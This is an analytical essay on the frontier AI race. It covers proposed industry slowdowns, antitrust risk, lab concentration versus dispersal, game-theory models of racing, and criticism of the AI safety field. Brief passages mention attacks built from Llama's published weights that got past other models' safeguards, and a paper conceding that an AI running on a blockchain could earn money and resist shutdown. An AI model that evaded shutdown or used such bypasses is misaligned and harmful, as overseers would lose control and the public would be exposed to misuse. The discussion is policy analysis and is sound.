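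According to Hoffman's *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wanted no part of an "AI OPEC". Hoffman also thought that cutthroat competition seemed "hard-coded" into technology executives. The critics object to this kind of explanation because it attributes the race to executives' temperament and leaves out the law and the investors.

Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

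Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

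The lawsuit shows that the legal risk is real, but it doesn't show that the companies broke the law. Publicly agreeing that the industry should slow down is different from promising a competitor to delay a particular model, and nobody has published such a promise.

On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These terms affect how a company supervises itself but don't commit it to wait for anyone else, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

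The next day an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The inquiry reportedly concerned AI safety and began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it was not a response to Amodei's plan.

### Pauses by single companies

The pauses that laboratories have announced were their own decisions. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On November 30, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that the company was using the time to strengthen safeguards and had moved dozens of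 engineers to safety and related work. Smaller research projects continued.

A pause by one company carries little antitrust risk, but its rivals can use the time to catch up. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a quarter of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues thought American companies had over their closest Chinese competitor. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January, but no other laboratory promised to join it.

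Amodei's second essay also discussed legislation, which would avoid the antitrust problem. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. As of December 2, no new law had followed, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

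The evaluators have also had trouble getting the access they were promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wrote that laboratories were letting them in but not giving them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a serious weakness because an evaluator who can't see secret projects can't tell whether a company is keeping its promise to slow down.

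### Admission or self-protection

These events could mean that the companies have admitted that competition is dangerous and that people can change it, or that their leaders want to protect their position. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that the proposals would create a cartel, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Both interpretations contradict the idea that competition is inevitable, since a cartel would also change it.

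If the companies sincerely want to slow down, they will probably accept delays that cost them money, let outsiders check their work, support rules that fall most heavily on themselves, and keep their promises after a rival overtakes them. If they are protecting a lead, they will probably want rules that burden smaller companies and call for restraint when rivals are catching up, and companies that are behind will probably refuse to join.

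Zuckerberg's refusal fits the second reading. But Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei in September, when Alberto thought their companies were well behind Anthropic and OpenAI. A simple story about leaders and followers doesn't explain their support, although they gave up nothing by expressing it.

The timing is ambiguous. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* notes that the second essay followed Google's release of Gemini 4, which some reviewers thought better than Claude at programming. The release can't explain the first essay, which came before it. Some people had dismissed the first essay as marketing for Anthropic's share sale, but Amodei repeated his argument and announced the delay after the sale.

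David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, accused Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations. OhmyNews puts current frontier models at about 10^27, so the rules would cover models trained with a hundredth as much compute, probably including those of some of Anthropic's smaller competitors. However, Sacks opposes the plan, and the European Union and Sanders use the same threshold though neither has a laboratory to protect.

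Amodei wrote that complying with a federal law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite, though Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws.

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence of sincerity so far, because it postponed a product that the company's investors were counting on. The evidence is still weak, because a company with more than $130 billion in cash can afford to wait six weeks. A longer delay after a competitor had clearly taken the lead, or support for a threshold high enough to cover only the largest laboratories, would be much harder to explain as self-protection.

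## Fewer laboratories or more

Unlike an agreement to slow down, some proposals would change the number of laboratories. People who favor consolidation want only a few, because they think a few laboratories would race less and be easier to inspect. People who favor deconcentration want to spread control over AI among more firms or more people. They regard concentrated control as one of the main dangers and expect many developers to keep one another in check.

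### Why costs favor a few firms

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, start from the fact that a frontier model costs a lot to train (over $100 million for GPT-4) but very little to run each additional time. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each job the model does for a customer costs $1. A laboratory that does a billion jobs has an average cost of $2 per job. If five laboratories split the same work equally, each has an average cost of $6 per job, and together they spend an extra $4 billion on training.

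One model can also plan a holiday or check computer code, so its owner can enter many markets without training a new model for each. Early leaders gain a further advantage from their users' data and their hold on scarce chips and engineers. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, with much more competition among weaker models. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Their prediction has only partly come true, because a few firms make the most capable models but keep overtaking one another. Vipra and Korinek had allowed for this, since a market as large as the whole economy might support more than one producer.

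A dominant laboratory could raise its prices, neglect quality or favor its own products. In 2023 OpenAI gave a few companies early access to GPT-4, including Stripe, in which Sam Altman had invested. If much of the economy ran on one model, an error in the model would spread to everything built on it, and the laboratory could ruin a business by cutting off its access. The laboratory would also have more money at stake when it lobbied, and more to spend on lobbying.

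Vipra and Korinek grant that concentration may help safety. They would prefer a responsible monopolist to breakneck competition, because society would have more time to understand and regulate AI. A monopolist also tends to sell less at a higher price, which helps if the product harms bystanders. But monopoly profits could pay for larger and more dangerous models sooner, and a few big buyers could corner the supply of chips and engineers.

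They propose keeping the market open to newcomers while regulating the leading developers like public utilities, with standards for safety, price and quality. They would break up companies only as a last resort, and by function. For example, an investor in a frontier laboratory might have to stay out of cloud computing and search. The two parts of the plan conflict somewhat, because the threat of newcomers gives a leading developer reason to keep its prices down but also to rush development.

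### The antimonopoly program

Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, object to an AI oligopoly because of its effects on prices, national security, inequality and democracy. The two law professors divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A firm that dominates one layer can disadvantage its competitors in the next. They prefer rules set in advance to antitrust suits, which take years and deal with one case at a time.

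Their strictest tool is structural separation, which limits the lines of business a firm may enter. A 1906 law stopped American railroads from carrying goods for companies in which they held a stake. The equivalent for AI would separate cloud computing from models and applications, so Google would have to split its data center business from the laboratory that makes Gemini. Regulators could enforce this fairly easily, since they would only have to check whether a company is in the forbidden business.

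Under nondiscrimination rules, a firm could stay in both businesses if it served competitors on the same terms as its own business, at published prices. Regulators would have to audit its conduct, which is harder than enforcing a separation. A duty to serve everyone could also conflict with safety. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in 2026, it treated customers unequally at the government's request. The rules would need an exception for such cases, and a laboratory might use it to favor companies it has ties to.

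Interoperability rules make it easier to switch suppliers. Telephone companies, for example, had to let customers keep their numbers when they changed provider. AI companies might have to accept requests in a common format, so that a business could replace one laboratory's model with another's without rewriting its software. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest federated learning, in which competitors train a shared model while each keeps its own data.

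Public cloud computing would give customers an alternative to the big providers. The program also includes cooperatives, which belong to the people or organizations that use them. Universities, nonprofits and the government could own a research cloud together, and smaller companies could own a commercial one.

Despite its name, the antimonopoly program also includes limits on entry. Governments license nuclear plants for safety, and they have restricted entry into other industries to prevent waste, as when American railroads built competing lines at great expense, then went bankrupt or merged. Narechania and Sitaraman think both reasons might apply to AI models. Their program could therefore leave three frontier laboratories in place and only stop them from dominating the businesses that depend on those laboratories.

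### The case for waiting

Other lawyers think it is too early to intervene. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, compares regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people before they commit crimes. He argues that partnerships between technology giants and laboratories make entry easier. Without Microsoft's commitment of about $13 billion, OpenAI might still be a little-known startup. The partnership also became less exclusive, as Microsoft lost its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025 and its right of first refusal that October. Barnett warns that if regulators disrupt such partnerships, only the giants will be able to afford to build frontier models.

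Some of his evidence is weak. He cites Nokia and BlackBerry as leaders that lost their markets quickly, but the iPhone and Android phones that replaced them have led for well over a decade. He also reports that 13 large technology firms invested in 648 AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025. That figure is the sum of each firm's total, so companies that took money from several of the firms, such as Anthropic, are counted more than once.

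Barnett's point about financing is stronger, and means strict separation could leave fewer laboratories instead of more. But he is concerned with competition rather than catastrophic risk. A partnership that helps a new laboratory enter the market adds a competitor to the race, although owning a stake gives the investor less reason to fear that laboratory's success.

### Safety arguments for dispersal

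Some people worried about AI catastrophe also oppose consolidation. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies treat people well partly because they need them. A government without productive citizens has no economy or army, so citizens have bargaining power. If AI can do the work, powerful people lose this reason to care about everyone else. A single AI project would make the problem worse, because whoever ran it would control both technological progress and production. Drago and Laine compare such a project to the temporary dictatorship that Marxist theory expected to wither away after the revolution, but which in practice gave Stalin enormous power and no reason to give it up.

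Drago and Laine accept that spreading powerful technology also helps people who want to cause havoc. They propose building defenses against catastrophe before spreading AI widely. Companies that make DNA to order would screen requests for dangerous sequences, cities would monitor wastewater for new diseases, and programmers would use AI to rewrite old, insecure software. Drago and Laine want governments to fund these defenses on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American program that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Since governments often seize new powers after a disaster, preventing one would also remove the main argument for centralizing AI.

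Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has a similar program called "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) presents it as a middle path between unchecked acceleration and authoritarian control. Coinlive reported that he would also make users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm, and build a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism into industrial hardware. The pause would be a central control held in reserve, despite his support for decentralization.

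Both programs need enough time to build the defenses. Drago and Laine estimated in 2025 that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability, based on a trend in which the length of task AI could handle doubled about every seven months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months, which would shorten the estimate to about four years. Cities might need longer than that to fit buildings with equipment that kills airborne germs, another defense on Drago and Laine's list.

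### Comparing the remedies threat by threat

Fewer laboratories would reduce some dangers and increase others:

| Threat | Fewer laboratories | More laboratories | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident from haste | Usually helps | Usually harms | Moderate: most models agree, but few studies test them |
| Misuse | Helps if the few restrict access | Harms, especially if anyone can download the models | Moderate: good on bypassed safeguards, weaker on actual harm |
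| Loss of control | Probably helps | Mixed: more checks but more risky attempts | Weak: mostly argument |
| Seizure of power | Harms, most of all if only one remains | Helps | Weak: historical comparisons and argument |
| Economic dependence | Harms | Helps with prices and outages, but not with lost work | Strong on prices in other industries, weak on lost work |

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, it can matter more which laboratories merge than how many remain. Suppose three laboratories have publicly known capabilities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.05 ahead, so the risk of disaster is 95 percent. If the top two merge into one laboratory as capable as the stronger was, the lead grows to 0.3 and the risk falls to 70 percent. If the second and third merge on the same terms, the risk stays at 95 percent. Breaking the leader into two equal laboratories that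 both stay ahead of the others would raise the risk to 100 percent. A break-up by function avoids this because it doesn't create another frontier laboratory.

There is little direct evidence about haste, and according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), nobody had yet studied safety investment in the AI market directly. Economic theory suggests that large first-mover advantages reward risk-taking, but companies also have reputations to protect. Narechania and Sitaraman think competition may improve quality, because police with several suppliers could drop a biased facial recognition system. But this depends on the police caring about the bias, which harms suspects rather than the customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes more generally that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them.

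Misuse depends more on access than on the number of developers. Ten laboratories that keep their models on their own servers may pose less risk than one that publishes its model for anyone to download. But an attacker needs only one poorly protected model, so adding laboratories can still increase the risk. If each of ten laboratories has an independent 5 percent chance of releasing such a model, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. There is also good evidence that one company's release can weaken another's safeguards. Vipra and Korinek describe how programmers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, though this doesn't show how much harm followed.

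More laboratories mean more chances for someone to lose control of a system, and two or three laboratories may be enough to test each other's models. Complete decentralization could make a system harder to stop. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, recommend that people govern AI projects by voting on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. They concede that an AI running on a blockchain network could earn its own money and be difficult to shut down, and that telling every voter about a dangerous discovery would make leaks more likely. These concessions deserve some weight because they run against the interests of their employer, a blockchain company that funded the paper.

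The strongest argument for spreading AI development across more laboratories is that it would make it harder for anyone to seize power, for the reasons Forethought gave against a single national project. Most of this benefit probably comes from the second and third laboratories, and a tenth would add much less. Having many laboratories might even make companies a weaker check on government. Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude would have mattered less if ten other companies had offered an equally good model without limits.

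Customers also benefit from having alternatives. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers could at least turn to other companies' models. But competition between laboratories doesn't solve the problem that worries Drago and Laine most, which is that workers lose bargaining power when AI replaces them, however many companies supply it. To keep that power, workers would need a share of the ownership, or work that AI can't do without them.

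### Few developers, many owners and users

The risks of haste and misuse are reasons to have few laboratories, while the risks of a seizure of power and economic dependence are reasons to spread control. A government could try to address both sets of risks by treating development, ownership and use separately. It might license three frontier laboratories, hold them all to the same minimum safety standard and separate them from cloud computing companies. A public fund could hold some of their shares for citizens. Thousands of businesses could adapt the models on the laboratories' own servers, so that attackers couldn't simply download the weights, and common formats could make it easy to switch between laboratories.

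Utility-style price regulation could also ease the race between laboratories. Regulators usually let a utility earn only a reasonable return on its capital. Applied to every laboratory, this limit would work like a profit cap that no domestic rival could escape. But a company that earns a fixed return on capital has a reason to build more than it needs. For a laboratory, that would mean more data centers and faster growth in computing power, unless regulators limited those too.

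With only three laboratories, losing one would also be serious. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum raises investment in safety, but that a strict one cuts profits and might drive a model provider out of the market. A regulator that feared this might enforce the minimum less strictly against a laboratory in financial trouble.

Broad ownership alone doesn't prevent a seizure of power. Citizens could own half of each laboratory through a fund and still have no way to stop its managers, or a president, from secretly using the best models. The fund would need voting rights, outside inspectors would need access to the models, and no single official should control both. Broad use has a similar limit, because a business that uses a model only through the laboratory's servers can lose access at any time.

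Laboratories could reduce that dependence by publishing older models once defenses against misuse are in place. Drago and Laine likewise propose protecting people first and spreading the technology afterward, though they oppose locking down the laboratories in the meantime. Before each release, a regulator could check, for example, whether DNA suppliers are screening their orders.

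## Whether these proposals answer the charge

People in AI safety have thought about changing the competition between laboratories, often in great detail. Whether that clears them depends on what they are accused of. A draft treaty on computing power is good evidence of the remedies someone favors, weaker evidence of how they explain the race, and no evidence about their colleagues who joined the race.

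### How the field explains the race

Safety researchers usually describe the race as a coordination problem, which implies that the race is not inevitable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off with an enforceable agreement. The paper rejects this argument on the grounds that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, that the winner might not be able to dominate anyone, and that a country can influence whether its rival races.

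A critic could accept all this and still object to the diagnosis, because the dilemma takes the payoffs as given when investors, corporate law and government policy help determine them. Saying only that the laboratories have a coordination problem doesn't explain why the prize is so large or who benefits from the lack of an agreement. Carrigan's complaint about Moloch is still fair against explanations that stop there.

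The AI safety researcher Katja Grace (2022) went further in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published before Carrigan or Morozov wrote. She argued that no technology is inevitable just because it is valuable. She pointed out that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement to avoid it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that economic forces are weaker than people think.

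Her examples show that restraint is common, but most of them involve research that had no huge industry behind it. Nuclear power, also on her list, is a better comparison for AI because companies had already invested heavily in it when opposition slowed it.

### Whether racing is rational

Grace also doubted that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In her basic game, building costs a player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Both should build. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, which costs each player 10. If that chance is 50 percent, a player can expect these payoffs:

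| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. But if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, a player should build regardless of what its rival does, and if it is above 90 percent, the player should never build.

These thresholds depend on numbers that Grace made up to illustrate the point, and the numbers treat destruction as no worse than losing to a rival. The thresholds seem to undermine her argument, because she reports that the median machine learning researcher puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. But if destruction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back once the risk exceeds about 8 percent, which is within that range. A player who is certain that the rival will build should still build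 too unless the risk exceeds 90 percent, because a second builder adds no danger in this game.

Another of her models leads to different advice, even when a rival is certain to race. The rival puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety cannot finish first. The player should still choose safety, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's system, and that protection is worth more than the lost chance of winning. This result depends on the rival using the safety work, which a rival in a hurry might not do.

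### Where the belief in a race came from

A country's beliefs about its rival matter a great deal in these games, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has spent years questioning them. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which he wrote with Stephen Cave, warned that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argued that China was not racing to AGI. Its leaders had not made AGI a national priority and mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI to help the economy. The race, they said, was between American companies, which used the fear of China to argue against regulation.

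Some later evidence supports them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judged in October that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. However, the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring ways to develop it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also accept that some rivalry over AI between the two countries is inevitable for now.

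Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, provides much of the explanation critics find missing. It describes how companies used the race to win government contracts and resist regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047 would let China take the lead.

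But Transformer also names people and organizations close to AI safety among those who spread the idea. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's view of AGI as a contest with China. Dario Amodei argued that democracies should develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provides most of Transformer's funding, so Transformer had little reason to exaggerate the foundation's role.

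Opponents of AI safety rules also treat competition as inevitable, and they may do so more often. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies in several countries present removing safeguards as necessary to win. Abiri thinks removing them gains very little, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months.

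The diagnosis charge is therefore too broad when applied to the whole field, but it is a fair criticism of some influential people in it, including some who told governments that the race was real and that their side had to win.

### What each proposal leaves fixed

The proposals answer the charge about remedies more directly, but they differ greatly in how much of the present industry they would leave in place.

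| Proposal | What it would change | What it would leave fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause or profit cap | Who receives extreme profits | Who controls the laboratories, and the number of competitors |
| Public ownership, as in the Sanders bill | Half the shares and votes in each large AI company | Competition between those companies and with China |
| Single national project | Who controls frontier work in one country, and how many laboratories do it | Competition between countries |
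| Joint project that replaces the laboratories | Who may do frontier work anywhere | The goal of building more capable AI, if researchers can make it safe |
| Joint project alongside the laboratories | The number of laboratories, which rises by one | Every existing laboratory and its investors |
| Public models and computing power | Who can afford to use or build AI | Private ownership of the leading laboratories |
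| Frontier license | Who may train or release a model, and how carefully | The profit motive, and competition between license holders |
| Compute cap with limits on research | The size of training runs and the pace of progress | Ownership of existing companies and models |
| Agreement to slow down | The pace | Owners, investors and the prize |
| Antimonopoly rules | The leading firms' power over suppliers and customers | The goal of building AGI, and perhaps the number of frontier laboratories |

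Critics can fairly say that a national project moves the race from companies to countries. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right about China, a national project might even start the international race it was supposed to win. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner and for the commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project, but it matters less for a project meant to go slowly.

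Critics can also say that a windfall clause shares the profits of the AI race without stopping it. This is mostly true of the terms that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested. Only a far larger pledge would make the race much safer, and no company has offered one.

A more basic objection is that most of the proposals keep the goal of building AGI. Only the compute cap would delay that goal for everyone, perhaps for decades, and even that proposal includes conditions for lifting the cap. Morozov would find little to like in these proposals. But this objection is about what people want to build, and someone could want a single public laboratory to build AGI slowly without thinking that competition is natural.

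But the goal and the race are hard to separate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because a race needs a finish line. AGI looks like a finish line to people who expect the first country to build it to dominate all the others. If they stopped expecting this, countries would still compete over AI, but a country that fell behind could hope to catch up. Any plan that keeps the goal has to deal with any participant who thinks cheating just before the finish would bring permanent victory.

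### What the field spends its effort on

A few people can write a proposal in a few months, so a long list of proposals doesn't show that a field takes them seriously. Grace's 2022 essay is useful evidence for the critics. She wrote that people worried about extinction had "historically dismissed and ignored" plans to slow AI down. She joked that they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it would be delusional to try to coordinate a lot of people. She said this was her own impression of a large community.

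The dates of the proposals fit her account. OpenAI promised in 2018 to help a rival, and the windfall clause dates from 2020, but nearly all the detailed plans for licenses, compute caps and joint laboratories appeared in 2023 or later. Critics writing in 2023 were describing a field that had only just begun to change. By 2025 MIRI had a team drafting a treaty, and in 2026 more than a thousand laboratory employees asked the government to help make a slowdown possible.

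A well-known 2023 survey of governance experts, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, also gives the critics some support. Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts from laboratories, universities and civil society 50 statements about what laboratories should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98 percent agreed that laboratories should, for example, assess risks before releasing a model and let outsiders audit it. None of the statements was about who should own the laboratories or how many there should be. The survey therefore can't show that the experts opposed such changes, but it suggests that the researchers were paying more attention to laboratories' practices than to the structure of the industry.

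There is less evidence about money. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. By comparison, the Windfall Trust and 13 other projects shared $1 million in OpenAI grants. These grants had different purposes and came from different donors, so they don't show how the field divides its budget. There appears to be no public breakdown of how much AI safety funding goes to changing the structure of the industry and how much to technical research or testing. Nor does anyone seem to have measured how governance researchers divide their time between the two.

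Public polls can't fill that gap, but they help show whether stronger proposals were politically hopeless. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 72 percent preferred to slow down AI development and 8 percent preferred to speed it up. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.

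Both organizations campaign for stronger rules. The 64 percent combines people who might accept a license with people who want a permanent ban, and respondents can say that AI should slow down without giving anything up. Neither result shows whether people would prefer licenses, a compute cap or public ownership, and no one seems to have published a poll in which the same sample chose between them. Still, the results make it harder to argue that safety advocates avoided strong measures because the public would never support them.

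### People who joined the race

Proposals do little to answer the charge about conduct. Grace observed in 2022 that many people from AI safety had gone into building more capable AI, and that some ran organizations doing this work. She reported that one reason people gave for not campaigning against it was that the builders were good friends of the safety community, and the community wanted to keep its influence with them. She answered that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so asking them to be more careful doesn't betray anyone.

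The ties have since become closer. Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025, according to Transformer. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essays about the race to AGI. It reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chip and data center companies, which would profit from the buildout he called for.

None of this establishes that the people involved made the race worse. Aschenbrenner's fund is small compared with what the laboratories spend. Anthropic's defenders can say that OpenAI, Google and Meta would have competed anyway, and that a less cautious company would not have postponed its main training run or refused the Pentagon's demands. Critics can reply that a strong new competitor gave the others a reason to hurry. Both claims depend on what would have happened without Anthropic, and nobody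 has good evidence about that.

### Accepting competition and wanting control

Other critics accuse the field of nearly the opposite fault, wanting to put AI under centralized control. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that fear of hypothetical systems draws attention, money and regulation away from the harm AI already does. It calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*. The investor Peter Thiel makes a similar complaint from a very different political position. According to Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, he warns that stories about existential threats prepare the way for global tyranny.

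The two complaints partly concern different people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) distinguishes a "dominance doctrine" from an "extinction doctrine". Supporters of the first believe that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it and use it to overpower everyone else, which is a reason to build it first, while supporters of the second expect any builder to lose control of it, which is a reason for nobody to build it. The paper cites Aschenbrenner and Amodei for parts of the first view. Andrea Miotti, who proposed a worldwide compute cap and helped design MAGIC, is one of its co-authors. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the doctrines are porous and that many experts hedge between them.

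Both complaints can also apply to one person. Aschenbrenner, without contradicting himself, takes the race abroad for granted and wants central control at home. Only the second complaint applies to MAGIC, because it would end the competition by giving one institution a monopoly. The complaints mostly don't apply to Drago and Laine, who want to spread control over AI.

Stopping a race between rich companies or powerful countries usually requires somebody with the power to enforce the rules, and that power can be abused. Critics who object to both the race and such an enforcer need another way to stop the race.

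Grace suggests that people can end up acting alike without a central authority, because they share an interest, fear disapproval or live under similar laws that their countries passed separately. Her example is a scientist in China who went to prison for using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos that became babies, although no world government had forbidden it. This kind of restraint could work for AI if most governments and researchers came to see superintelligence as dangerous to themselves. It would work poorly while building superintelligence brings profit and prestige.

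### What would make each charge stand

To establish the diagnosis charge, critics would need a broad sample of the field's writing, including policy papers and funding applications as well as famous essays. Readers could record whether each text attributes the race to investors, law and government policy, or only to game theory and human nature. They would need a stricter measure than Oldenburg and Papyshev's, which can count a warning as fatalism. If most of the texts never mentioned who profits from the race or who wrote its rules, the charge would hold despite what Grace and Ó hÉigeartaigh have written.

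Testing the charge about remedies requires records of money and staff time over several years, and an agreed definition of structural change. The charge already looks weak against MIRI and a few other organizations if treaties and compute caps count, though it might still hold for the field as a whole. It looks much stronger if only changes in ownership and profit count, because safety groups have put little visible effort into those since OpenAI gave up its profit cap.

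To prove the conduct charge, critics would have to show that safety-minded founders and investors changed what their rivals did. Good evidence would include internal documents showing that OpenAI or Google moved up a release because of Anthropic, or proof that Anthropic attracted money that would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI. The companies have little reason to publish such documents, but the consumers' antitrust suit might bring some out if it lasts long enough for the plaintiffs to demand the companies' release plans.
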